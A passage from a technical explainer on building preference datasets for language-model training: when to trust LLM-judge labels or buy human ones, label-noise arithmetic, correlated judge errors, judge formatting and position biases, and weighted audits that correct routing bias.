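The simpler methods trained only on pairs that the annotator had labelled, while *CoAct* also used the model's confident labels and new questions written by the model. Without those additions, its accuracy with Llama3-8B was 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct, below the best simpler method on all three. Its MATH score was also slightly below the 12.1% for random selection. The advantage came from training on the checked labels together with many unchecked ones, because finding more mistakes did not produce a better set of training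 pairs on its own.

### What a noisy label is worth

*CoAct* includes a formula for the value of adding AI labels to clean ones. If there are N clean labels and M AI labels, each with probability ε of being wrong, the effective number of clean labels is

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N+M(1-2\epsilon)^2$$

In a dataset with 1,000 clean labels and 9,000 AI labels that are wrong 20% of the time, each AI label is worth (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36 clean labels. The whole dataset is therefore worth 1,000 + 3,240 = 4,240 clean labels. At an error rate of 40%, each AI label would be worth only 0.04 clean labels, and at 50% it would be worth nothing.

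The paper's theorem concerns the gap between the trained language model and the best possible one. The bound on this gap shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so adding the AI labels reduces it by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}240}{1{,}000}}\approx 2.06$$

This figure is better read as a ceiling than as a guaranteed improvement. The proof shows that a noisy label carries at most (1 − 2ε)² times as much information as a clean one, but then uses this maximum as the actual amount. A noisy label carries that much only on pairs where clean labels would split evenly. If clean labels favoured one answer 95% of the time on every pair, each AI label would be worth about 0.10 clean labels by the proof's formula, and the factor would fall from 2.06 to about 1.4. The theorem also compares upper bounds on the gaps for the two training sets, and the actual gaps need not have the same ratio.

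A bigger problem for preference data is the assumption of symmetric noise, meaning that every AI label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the answers are like. Suppose instead that the judge is right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the other 20%, where a short answer is better but the judge picks a long one. The overall error rate is still 20%, but the mixed dataset now has these labels for the short-answer pairs:

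| Type of noise | Right labels | Wrong labels | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 1,640 | 360 | 82% |
| All mistakes on the short-answer pairs | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |

The reward model would still learn that the short answers are better if the noise were symmetric, but with concentrated mistakes it would learn the opposite, and more AI labels would reinforce that error. Repeating the 200 human labels four times, as *RLTHF* does by default, would raise the share of correct labels only to 31%. Removing the judge's labels for this group would leave 200 labels, all correct. This may help explain why human corrections in *RLTHF* achieved so little without back-off and amplification.

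The results in *CoAct* don't fit symmetric noise either. GPT-5 disagreed with about 18% to 22% of the labels from Llama3-8B on the mathematics datasets, but with more than 80% of the confident labels chosen by distance. This concentration of mistakes makes it possible to direct annotators to them, but it also makes the formula unreliable for deciding how many AI labels to add.

### Where to spend the next human label

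The procedures differ in what people look at, and each has a type of mistake that it is likely to miss:

| Procedure | What people label | Mistakes it may miss | Annotator in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLTHF* | Pairs whose LLM label a reward model contradicts | Consistent ones that the reward model has learned | Stored human labels, a fifth to a quarter of them reversed |
| Liu and colleagues | A verified set that guides and tests the models | Those on types of pair absent from the verified set | Fewer than 20 people with LLM tools |
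| *CoAct* | Inconsistent labels, and confident ones far from verified questions | Confident ones on questions close to verified ones | GPT-5 with the correct answers |

A project can estimate the value of correcting labels from two accuracy rates. If a person's label replaces the judge's, the expected gain is the person's accuracy minus the judge's accuracy on those pairs. These invented rates show how much the gain can vary:

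| Pairs | Judge right | Person right | Gain from 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 60% | 80% | 20 more correct |
| High confidence, chosen at random | 92% | 85% | 7 fewer correct |
| High confidence, in a group with known errors | 50% | 80% | 30 more correct |

It makes sense to send uncertain pairs to human annotators when the annotators are clearly more accurate than the judge on those pairs. This is more likely for the dialysis dose, if the annotator is a pharmacist, than for the goldfish poems. It also makes sense to start with uncertain pairs when the judge's mistakes have little in common, because correcting one mistake then gives little information about the next pair.

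Labels the judge is confident about need to be chosen for human review more selectively, because having one person relabel a random sample could make the dataset worse, as in the table. A small random check is still worthwhile if the project uses it to look for groups of mistakes with a shared cause, such as the judge preferring long answers or misreading the project's refusal policy. The project can then send the whole group to people or remove the judge's labels from it. Distance from verified pairs is a promising way to find candidates for review, but the evidence comes from mathematics and physics, so the method needs testing on ordinary preferences.

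A human label can have a larger effect as an example for the judge than as a correction, which directly fixes at most one label. If 2,000 verified pairs, used as examples, raised a judge's accuracy from 75% to 80% on 100,000 other pairs, they would fix 5,000 labels, or 2.5 per human label. This should work best when the mistakes share a cause that examples can convey, such as the project's rule on when a short answer is better. Examples will help less when the judge lacks knowledge, because it can't infer the dose of one drug from a verified dose of another.

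Before committing its budget, a project can test whether human-labelled examples improve the judge. It could buy 500 human labels, put the most relevant ones in the judge's prompt and measure the judge's accuracy on a separate random sample of human-labelled pairs. If accuracy hardly changes, the next human labels should be used to correct the judge's mistakes. The examples can't also be used to calibrate the acceptance threshold, because the judge would have seen some of the labels meant to test it.

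## Deciding how many labels to buy for each pair

When a router sends a pair to human annotators, it must also set how many of them label it. A single label is often wrong, but each additional label is less likely to change the result. The router must also set how many verdicts to collect from LLM judges. Extra verdicts cost only cents but tend to repeat the same mistakes.

### Two labels, and a third if they disagree

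Suppose each annotator picks the better answer with probability p, independently of the others. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the probability that the majority of 2N + 1 annotators is right:

$$q=\sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{2N+1}{i}p^{2N+1-i}(1-p)^i$$

If p is 75%, the majority of three is right 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 84.4% of the time.

The project doesn't have to buy all three labels at once. If the first two annotators agree, a third can't change the majority. Two annotators agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, so the project needs a third label for only 37.5% of pairs, or 2.375 labels per pair on average. The same idea works for five annotators, stopping as soon as three of them agree:

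| Rule | Average labels per pair | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 1 | 75.0% |
| Up to three | 2.375 | 84.4% |
| Up to five | 3.77 | 89.6% |

Going from one label to up to three adds 6.8 percentage points of accuracy per extra label. Going from three to five adds 3.8.

These figures assume that every pair is equally hard. Suppose everyone is right on half of the pairs and guesses on the other half. The average annotator is still right 75% of the time, but so is the majority of three, because the majority of three random guesses is right only half the time. The figures also assume that annotators are equally good. If three people are right 65%, 75% and 85% of the time, their majority is right 84.9% of the time, so asking only the best of them would be slightly more accurate and cost less.

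Sheng and colleagues warn against always giving the next label to the pair with the most evenly split vote. With annotators who are right 60% of the time, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about the winner, but it is as evenly split as a vote of 3 to 2. Under this rule, such pairs keep getting labels, while a pair on which the first three annotators all made the same mistake never gets another. In Sheng and colleagues' simulations, the rule eventually did worse than giving every example the same number of labels.

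One recommended approach is to estimate the probability that the current majority is wrong. Assuming every vote share is equally likely beforehand, this probability is 34% after a vote of 3 to 2, 19% after 12 to 8 and 6% after 3 to 0. The best rule tested multiplies this estimate by a model's uncertainty about the example and takes the square root, so an example has low priority for more labels if either value is low. Decision trees trained on the resulting labels averaged 79.5% accuracy across 12 datasets, compared with 73.7% when every example got equally many labels, 76.4% with the votes alone and 78.8% with the model alone. The annotators in these experiments were simulated, with a random 40% of their labels wrong, so the method could help less with real annotators who share a bias.

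A project also needs a limit for pairs like the two goldfish poems, which could otherwise need dozens of labels. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a simple rule under which a project stops buying labels for an example once confidence in its combined label passes a threshold or the number of labels reaches a maximum. If people are still split at the maximum, the project can store the split as the label.

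### Another label or another pair

The money for a second label on one pair could instead buy the first label on a new pair. The better choice depends partly on what the labels are for.

When comparing two models, labeling new pairs is usually better than relabeling old ones. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that with a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many examples gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two binary classifiers. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception. A judge or reward model that chooses between A and B is a binary classifier, so the result applies to choosing between two judges or two reward models.

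For example, suppose two judges are right on 80% and 85% of pairs, their errors are independent, and the project can afford 3,000 human labels that are each right 75% of the time. Label noise reduces the expected gap between the judges from 5 points to 2.5 with single labels and 3.4 with a majority of three. The larger gap is easier to see, but three labels per pair leave only 1,000 pairs to measure it on. The approximate chance of picking the worse judge is:

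| Labels per pair | Pairs | Chance of picking the worse judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.5% |
| 2, and a third if they disagree | about 1,260 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.2% |

Dorner and Hardt leave open whether buying a third label only when the first two disagree could compete with buying a single label per pair. Here, this approach reduces the disadvantage relative to single labels but doesn't remove it.

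The theorem assumes that label errors don't favour the worse classifier and that unlabelled examples cost almost nothing. If human annotators and one of the judges both favour long answers, the labels could systematically favour that judge, and adding more pairs would then only make the wrong result look more certain.

Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for measuring a model's accuracy, as opposed to finding which model is better. With labels that are right 75% of the time, a judge with a true accuracy of 85% would match only about 67.5% of them, however many pairs the project labelled. Using the majority of three labels for each pair would raise the agreement rate to about 74%. This is a good reason to buy several labels for each pair in the calibration set, even if most other pairs get one.

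The evidence on training is more mixed. Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling a set of 100 examples was better than adding new ones when labels were 60% accurate, but adding new examples was better than relabelling a set of 50 when labels were 80% accurate. Repeated labels help most when labels are very noisy and more examples would improve the model little. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer examples repeatedly when examples are cheap and annotators are accurate enough. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2021 study by Chen, Yu and Bowman that reached the same conclusion for fine-tuning language models with realistic label noise.

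The cost of a new example can reverse this. When a new example cost three times as much as a label, Sheng and colleagues found that five labels per example were better than one on 11 of their 12 datasets and about equal on the other, again with labels of 60% accuracy. New preference pairs are usually cheap, because a language model can write two answers for a cent or two. But realistic prompts can be scarce. If a pharmacist has to write each question about dialysis doses, a second label on an existing pair may cost less than a new question.

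### Why extra judges add so little

The formula for a majority vote assumes that annotators make independent mistakes. LLM judges often don't. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A correlation ρ of 0 means one judge's mistakes give no information about another's, and 1 means all the judges fail on the same pairs. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent ones. A thousand such judges would still count as fewer than 2, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ.

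*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on language-inference items that 100 people had labelled. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges, and five of the models would have provided 90% of that. The panel's majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0% of items, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be from nine independent judges.

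The best single judge in the panel scored 71.8% on that dataset, almost the same as the panel, and beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. A project would need human labels to find out which judge is best, but would then need only one call per pair. More sophisticated ways of combining the nine votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority views. On preference pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Kohli's panel was equivalent to only 2.0 on RewardBench pairs, so the effective number of judges depends on both the panel and the data. A project can calculate this number for its own judges from a few hundred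 pairs with human labels.

Ignoring the correlation can also make a difference look real when it isn't. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges each voted on 100 pairs. A test that treated the 1,000 votes as independent gave a z-score of 2.03, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation reduced the z-score to 1.52.

Adding judges soon stops helping. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li and colleagues found that 32 judges counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 when each vote was scored as right or wrong.

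Replacing judges helped more than adding them. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. They also looked for the most varied panel that was still more accurate than the original. To form it, they replaced judges ranked between 1st and 6th in individual accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can therefore be a better addition to a panel if it makes different mistakes. The researchers measured these gains on the same items they used to choose the replacements, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

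Calling the same judge repeatedly is usually even less useful, because the repeats share all of its biases and mostly give the same verdict, as they did in Banerjee and colleagues' study.

The formula also applies to human annotators. Three annotators with an error correlation of 0.2 count as 2.1 independent annotators, so the 84.4% above would be too high for them.

### When to stop calling judges

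A project can use a small set of human labels to decide whether another judge is worth calling. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) adds judges one at a time and measures how much each one reduces the squared error in predicting the human label, given the judges already in the panel. If a panel gives response A a probability of 0.7 and people chose A, the squared error is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09.

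One method classifies a judge as a copy if it adds almost nothing to the current panel, a complement if it improves predictions in general, and a specialist if it helps on a particular type of pair. The method drops copies, uses complements on every pair, and uses specialists only on the relevant type. It stops adding judges when no remaining judge would reduce the average squared error by at least 0.005.

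| Dataset | Best single judge | All seven judges | Selected judges | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 62.6% | 61.9% | 62.6% | 1.0 |
| RewardBench | 96.8% | 96.2% | 96.6% | 1.8 |
| LLMBar | 68.2% | 66.9% | 73.3% | 3.5 |

On Chatbot Arena, which is the closest of these to ordinary preference labelling, the method stopped after one judge, and using all seven would have lowered accuracy slightly. On LLMBar, which tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, calling specialists raised accuracy by 5.1 points over the best single judge. But the method's input included whether each LLMBar pair came from the natural set or one of the deliberately misleading sets. A project labelling real answers wouldn't have that information, so it would need another way to recognise which pairs suit each specialist.

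Calling every judge can still be best if a trained model combines their verdicts. Zhu and colleagues found that this reduced the squared error on RewardBench to 0.020, compared with 0.029 for their selected judges. Judge calls are cheap, so the extra ones may be worthwhile on RewardBench, but they would not be on Chatbot Arena, where the error fell only from 0.232 to 0.229.

### Giving noisy pairs more calls

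Some judges give each answer a score, and the score can change from one call to the next. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, propose giving the next call to the answer with the highest value of

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i}$$

where σᵢ² is the variance of the scores for answer i and nᵢ is the number of calls so far. The project doesn't know the variances at first, so it starts with a few calls for every answer to estimate them. Each answer ends up with a share of the calls roughly proportional to its variance.

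Suppose the scores of two answers have variances of 9 and 1, and the budget is 20 calls. With ten calls each, the standard errors of the average scores are 0.95 and 0.32. Under the rule, the first answer gets 18 calls and the second gets two, so both standard errors are 0.71. Saha and colleagues report that their method needs about half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to reach the same worst-case error.

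This division is best only if the goal is to limit the largest error. To minimise the total squared error, the calls should be divided in proportion to the standard deviations, which are 3 and 1, giving 15 calls and 5. The general rule comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, who also allow several judges with different prices. For each answer, they recommend using only the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. A judge that costs one cent per call and has a variance of 4 is better than one that costs five cents and has a variance of 1, because for the same five cents, the average of five calls to the cheaper judge has a variance of 0.8.

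Both methods assume that a judge's scores average out to the true score. Extra calls don't remove any remaining bias, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge could be important in practice. The methods help reduce random variation in scores, but a project can't use them to decide when to replace a judge's label with a human one.

They can also spend most of the budget on matters of taste. Saha and colleagues give "What makes effective leadership?" as an example of a question whose scores vary widely. Extra calls there help estimate an average score but may do little to identify a better answer. With votes in place of scores, the rule would direct extra calls to the goldfish poems, as selecting pairs by entropy does.

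### A budget for 10,000 pairs

The following example uses invented numbers. A project has 10,000 pairs, each judge verdict costs $0.02 and each human label costs $2. The judge is confident about 7,000 pairs and uncertain about the other 3,000:

| Pairs | Judge right | One person right |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 confident | 92% | 90% |
| 3,000 uncertain | 60% | 75% |

If errors are independent within each group, the project's main options are:

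| Plan | Cost | Labels right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge only | $200 | 82.4% |
| One person on each uncertain pair | $6,200 | 86.9% |
| A second person only if the first contradicts the judge | $8,900 | 88.0% |
| Up to three people on each uncertain pair | $14,450 | 89.7% |
| One person on every pair, no judge | $20,000 | 85.5% |

Asking one person about each uncertain pair corrects 450 more labels than it makes wrong, at $13 per additional correct label. Letting up to three people vote adds another 281 correct labels at $29 each.

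The plan with a second person treats the judge as one of three voters. If the first person agrees with the judge, the project keeps that label, and otherwise the second person decides. This plan uses an average of 1.45 human labels per uncertain pair and labels 78.75% of those pairs correctly. Each additional correct label costs $24 compared with the one-person plan, so this is a reasonable compromise for a project that can't afford up to three people per pair. Its advantage over the one-person plan would shrink if people and the judge tended to make the same mistakes.

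Using one person for every pair costs the most and is less accurate than any plan that sends only the uncertain pairs to people. On the confident pairs, it replaces the judge's labels, which are 92% accurate, with human labels that are 90% accurate. Adding a single human label to the judge's verdict on these pairs would never justify changing the verdict, because the judge is more likely to be right when the two disagree. Using up to three people would give the right label on 97.2% of the confident pairs, but each additional right label would cost about $84.

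The result also depends on the judge's confidence being informative. If the project chose 3,000 pairs at random and sent each to one person, the cost would still be $6,200, but only 83.3% of the final labels would be right.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ACT as Human*, start with a fixed number of human reviews. One LLM labels every example, another estimates the probability that each label is wrong, and people review labels within the budget. The review can simply cover the labels with the highest estimated error probabilities. It can also be random, with a probability of

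$$\pi_i=\frac{B\,\hat\epsilon_i}{\sum_j\hat\epsilon_j}$$

where B is the number of reviews the project can afford and ε̂ᵢ is the estimated error probability for label i. With 300 reviews and estimates that add up to 200, a label with an estimated error probability of 40% has a 60% chance of review, and one with 5% has a 7.5% chance.

To correct every mistake, a project needs to budget for human review of at least as many labels as the LLM judge gets wrong, even with a perfect error detector. Real detectors also flag correct labels, so the project needs a buffer. In the invented example, the judge is wrong on 1,760 pairs (17.6%). Reviewing the 3,000 uncertain pairs adds a buffer of 12.4 percentage points but covers only 1,200 of the mistakes, because the other 560 are among the confident labels.

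Lin and colleagues report that models trained on the partly reviewed data came within 2% of models trained on fully human-labelled data on most of their datasets, while saving up to 90% of the cost of human labelling. Their tasks were image classification, text classification and questions about images. They treated human labels as correct, which is a much bigger assumption for preference pairs. In the example above, one person would mislabel a quarter of the uncertain pairs.

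### When human labels stop paying

The most important number in this budget is how much more accurate people are than the judge on the uncertain pairs. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only the accuracy of one person on those pairs:

| One person right | Labels right with one person | Cost per additional right label | Labels right with up to three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86.9% | $13 | 89.7% |
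| 70% | 85.4% | $20 | 87.9% |
| 65% | 83.9% | $40 | 85.9% |
| 60% | 82.4% | no gain | 83.8% |
| 55% | 80.9% | fewer right | 81.6% |

If annotators are right on only 60% of the uncertain pairs, they are no more accurate than the judge, so spending $6,000 on one human label per pair would add nothing. Using up to three people per pair would raise the dataset's accuracy by 1.4 points, but each additional correct label would cost over $100. If annotators are right only 55% of the time, even three people per pair would make the dataset slightly less accurate than the judge's labels alone, which are 82.4% correct. A single human label per pair would also add nothing if a better judge were right on 75% of the uncertain pairs.

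A project can estimate the accuracy of both its annotators and its LLM judge before it spends its labeling budget. It could take 200 uncertain pairs, buy one ordinary human label for each, and compare that label and the judge's with a careful decision by several experts. This would usually be enough to detect a 15-point accuracy advantage for people, but not a five-point one.

Replacing the uncertain pairs can be much cheaper than having humans label them. To get 10,000 confident labels, the project would need to judge about 14,300 pairs, which would cost $286 plus the cost of writing the extra answers. About 92% of the labels would be right, more than under any plan in the budget. But the dataset would then leave out all the uncertain pairs, which may include the dialysis questions that the finished model most needs to learn from. Human labels therefore make more sense when the project needs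 those pairs. If it only needs more correct labels, it should look for more pairs that the judge can label confidently.

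## Finding and correcting the bias that routing leaves in the data

In the budget for 10,000 pairs, the judge is confident about 7,000 and wrong on 8% of those. The router accepts these 560 wrong labels without human review. If the mistakes share a cause, such as a preference for long answers, a reward model trained on the labels will learn that preference. Routing also distorts the human labels, because they all come from the 3,000 uncertain pairs. They show what people think about hard pairs, which may differ from what they think in general.

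### Biases that survive a confidence threshold

A calibrated threshold limits how many accepted labels are wrong, but the wrong labels can still all be biased in the same direction. *Judging the Judges*, from April 2026, measured several such biases in five judges. To test for formatting bias, it used 50 pairs in which both answers had the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other in plain prose. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose ranged from 10 percentage points for GPT-4o to 76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

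Markdown may simply be easier to read, so two people also compared 30 of the pairs:

| Who chose | Markdown | Prose | Markdown rate compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | +40 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | +33 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | +27 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | +17 points |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | −3 points |

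The gap for Llama is probably too small, because Llama declared ties and the human annotators didn't. When Llama picked a winner, it chose markdown 22 times out of 23.

The human sample is tiny, so the human rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, but even a human rate of 70% would be well below the rates for Claude and the two Gemini models. The two annotators, one of whom was the study's author, agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

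Length bias differed between judges. Given an answer and a version almost three times as long with no new facts, Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer one by 24 to 44 points. GPT-4o had almost no preference, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter one. The judges didn't consistently favour answers from their own model family.

Position bias was at most 4 points, but the test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily call a tie. On 400 real comparisons from MT-Bench, GPT-4o called 14 ties when it judged each pair once. When the study also had it judge each pair in the swapped order and counted a changed verdict as a tie, the total rose to 83. The order, or chance variation between calls, therefore changed roughly one verdict in six.

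These judges are well behind the strongest models of 2026. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, on answers made of true and false statements. They added empty elaboration to some answers regardless of quality. Correcting for elaboration helped each of five cheap judges find 1.0 to 1.6 more of the five best answers in sets of thirty, but it didn't help the strongest judges. But a judge that can count factual errors might still favour the longer of two equally correct answers.

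Their estimates also show how a biased label can pass a router's confidence threshold. For Llama-3.1-8B, the elaboration effect was 1.78 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so this judge would choose an elaborated answer over an equally good plain one 86% of the time (σ(1.78) ≈ 0.86). If its confidence were about as high, a router with a threshold of 0.85 would accept the label.

Better prompts only partly help. In *Judging the Judges*, step-by-step analysis reduced the markdown bias from 76 to 60 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 68 to 49 for Claude. A prompt that combined this analysis with a marking scheme and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its markdown bias rose from 68 to 73 points. A project therefore can't conclude from higher agreement that a particular bias has shrunk.

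### Why more verdicts don't reveal the bias

It's tempting to estimate a judge's formatting bias from its verdicts and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues prove that this can't work without further information. They model the probability that a judge prefers answer A, shown first, as

$$P(A)=\sigma\big(\theta_A-\theta_B+c\,(x_A-x_B)+\kappa\big)$$

where θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for a markdown answer and 0 for a plain one, c is the formatting bias and κ is the preference for whichever answer comes first.

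Suppose a markdown answer leads a plain one by 2 on this scale. The markdown answer could be better by 2 and the judge unbiased, or the answers could be equally good and the judge biased toward markdown by 2. Adding 2 to the quality of every markdown answer and subtracting 2 from the bias c leaves every predicted verdict the same, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two explanations. In the researchers' experiments, 26 times as many comparisons added no information about c.

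Statistical software will still return an estimate if it assumes that quality and formatting are unrelated. Assuming that quality and length are unrelated improved results on LLMBar, where the worse answers are often superficially appealing, but worsened them on two other benchmarks, SummEval and Nectar. According to the researchers, the correction removes real differences in quality when longer answers tend to be better.

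One remedy is to show the judge the same content in both formats, as the markdown test did. The quality is then equal, so any preference is bias. Another is to apply a correction only if it improves agreement with a few trusted labels. With at least ten such labels, the researchers' test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although they can only say that the true rate of wrong approvals is at most 6%.

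### Correcting position bias with DIAL

Position bias is easier to estimate because a project can swap the answers without changing their quality. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use this in a method published in September 2026. For each judge, they model the log-odds of preferring A as

$$s_A-s_B+b \quad\text{(A first)},\qquad s_A-s_B-b \quad\text{(A second)}$$

where s is the judge's underlying score for an answer and b is its position effect.

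Suppose a judge picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Half the difference, 0.90, is the position effect b. The average, 1.30, is the judge's preference for A without that effect, which corresponds to a probability of 79%. Averaging the two probabilities directly would give 75%. DIAL estimates one b for each judge from all of that judge's comparisons, without human labels.

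The human labels are used to bring the judges' preferences closer to people's. DIAL combines the scores from many judges into a consensus and uses human comparisons to estimate how strongly people share it. After the researchers' preprocessing, Chatbot Arena has 20 chatbots, so ranking them from human comparisons alone requires estimating 19 independent scores, while rescaling the consensus requires estimating one number. If human scores are a multiple of the consensus, the theory predicts that rescaling will have one-nineteenth of the excess error for the same number of human labels. If they aren't, an adaptive version gives the human comparisons more weight. It chooses the weight by approximating how well each setting would predict a human comparison left out of the fit.

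Cai and colleagues tested this with 21 judges and more than 410,000 judgements. On Chatbot Arena, the human-only model needed at least 800 labels to give finite scores in every random split of the data. DIAL's rankings agreed well with held-out human rankings with fewer labels. DIAL also remained stable when the judges saw nearly all pairs in one order, which badly affected a method that ignored position.

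DIAL ranks chatbots, so it doesn't identify which individual preference labels are wrong. Rescaling the consensus also can't remove a bias that the judges share. If all 21 judges overrate chatbots that use markdown, those chatbots keep their inflated ranks until the adaptive version has enough human comparisons to move them. A labelling project can borrow the position step, but it should be careful with the calibration step, because the theory behind it assumes that human comparisons are drawn at random, while a router sends humans the hard pairs.

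### What human labels on hard pairs leave out

In the budget example, the judge is right on 82.4% of all pairs but only 60% of the uncertain ones. A team that checked the judge only on the pairs routed to humans would estimate its accuracy at 60%. The team might then replace a good judge, or pay for human labels on pairs that don't need them.

Weighting can correct for kinds of pair that are rare in a sample, but not for kinds that are absent. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) relies on two standard conditions. The first is that every kind of pair has some chance of getting a human label. The second is that, among pairs with the same recorded features, which ones get labeled does not depend on the label people would give.

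A router that never sends people the pairs with low estimated uncertainty violates the first condition. A project can violate the second by letting annotators skip pairs they can't decide on, because the remaining labels then make people's preferences look clearer than they are.

Averaging the judge's labels over the whole dataset isn't a substitute because, as Frauen and colleagues point out, any bias in the judge carries over into the average.

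### An audit with known probabilities

The remedy is to give every pair a known, non-zero probability π of human labelling. For uncertain pairs, π can be 1. For confident pairs, it might be 5%, with a random number generator choosing the pairs and the annotators not seeing the judge's label. The project then estimates the average human label as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\text{judge}_i+\frac{S_i\,(\text{human}_i-\text{judge}_i)}{\pi_i}\right]$$

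where S is 1 if a person labelled the pair and 0 otherwise. A pair with π = 5% has one chance in twenty of being audited, and its correction counts twenty times if it is. Over many possible audits these balance out, so the average equals the average human label, however biased the judge is.

A 5% audit of the 7,000 accepted pairs buys about 350 labels. With an error rate of 8%, people should find about 28 mistakes, which stand for 28 × 20 = 560 in the full set. The standard error is

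$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08\times 0.92+0.08\times(1/0.05-1)}{7{,}000}}\approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 11%.

The same labels can correct other averages. Suppose the judge picked the longer answer on 4,900 of the 7,000 pairs, or 70%. In 25 of the 28 mistakes, the judge picked the longer answer and people preferred the shorter one. In the other three, it was the reverse. The corrected count is 4,900 − 25 × 20 + 3 × 20 = 4,460, or 64%.

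Suppose people also chose the longer answer on 1,500 of the 3,000 uncertain pairs. All 3,000 have human labels, so they need no weighting. Across the whole dataset, people would then choose the longer answer on an estimated 5,960 of 10,000 pairs, or 60%. Pooling all 3,350 human labels without weights would give 51%, because uncertain pairs would be overrepresented.

The calculation assumes that the audit label is correct. If one annotator is right on 90% of confident pairs, as in the budget example, and the errors are independent, a single label would disagree with the judge 16% of the time, twice the judge's true error rate. Using up to three people per pair would reduce this to about 10%. At $2 a label, that raises the cost of the audit from $700 to about $1,530, still far less than the $6,000 for one label on every uncertain pair.

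### Where the method comes from

*Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) proposed this way of combining a model's predictions with selectively collected labels. The formula is a version of augmented inverse propensity weighting, an older method for handling missing data. If every pair has the same π, it becomes prediction-powered inference, in which a random labelled sample corrects a model's average prediction. In tests on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, the method needed up to about 80% fewer labels than a conventional estimate.

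They set π in proportion to the model's estimated uncertainty, so that more labels go where it is likely to be wrong. Within the accepted pairs, this may gain little. Suppose the 7,000 pairs consist of 6,000 with very high confidence and 1,000 just above the threshold. These are the standard errors for three ways of spending 350 labels, if confidence is informative (4% and 32% wrong) and if it isn't (8% wrong in both groups):

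| Audit rate: very confident, less confident | Informative confidence | Uninformative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 4%, 11% | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 2.5%, 20% | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |

For right-or-wrong labels, the best audit rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the error rate, as in the middle row. Making it proportional to the error rate itself, as in the last row, gives no advantage here and is clearly worse if the judge's confidence is misleading. A very small π is a problem because a mistake found at π = 0.5% counts 200 times. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) deals with this by mixing uncertainty-based and uniform sampling according to how good it estimates the uncertainty scores to be. A uniform audit of the accepted pairs is a reasonable start for a project that hasn't tested its judge's confidence.

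Using the judge's probability in the formula, instead of a 0 or 1, can also make the estimate more precise. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) compared the two on three text-classification datasets with three LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5. After human correction, probabilities reduced the error of the regression estimates in all nine comparisons, by 3% to 21%, but without the correction they helped in only five.

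### How many human labels a judge can save

In the example, the corrected share of 64% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 350 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.6 points, and matching the corrected estimate's precision would take about 920 human labels. Using the judge's labels therefore improves precision as much as adding about 570 human labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show how far such savings can go. With an unlimited supply of judge labels, the judge multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

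$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

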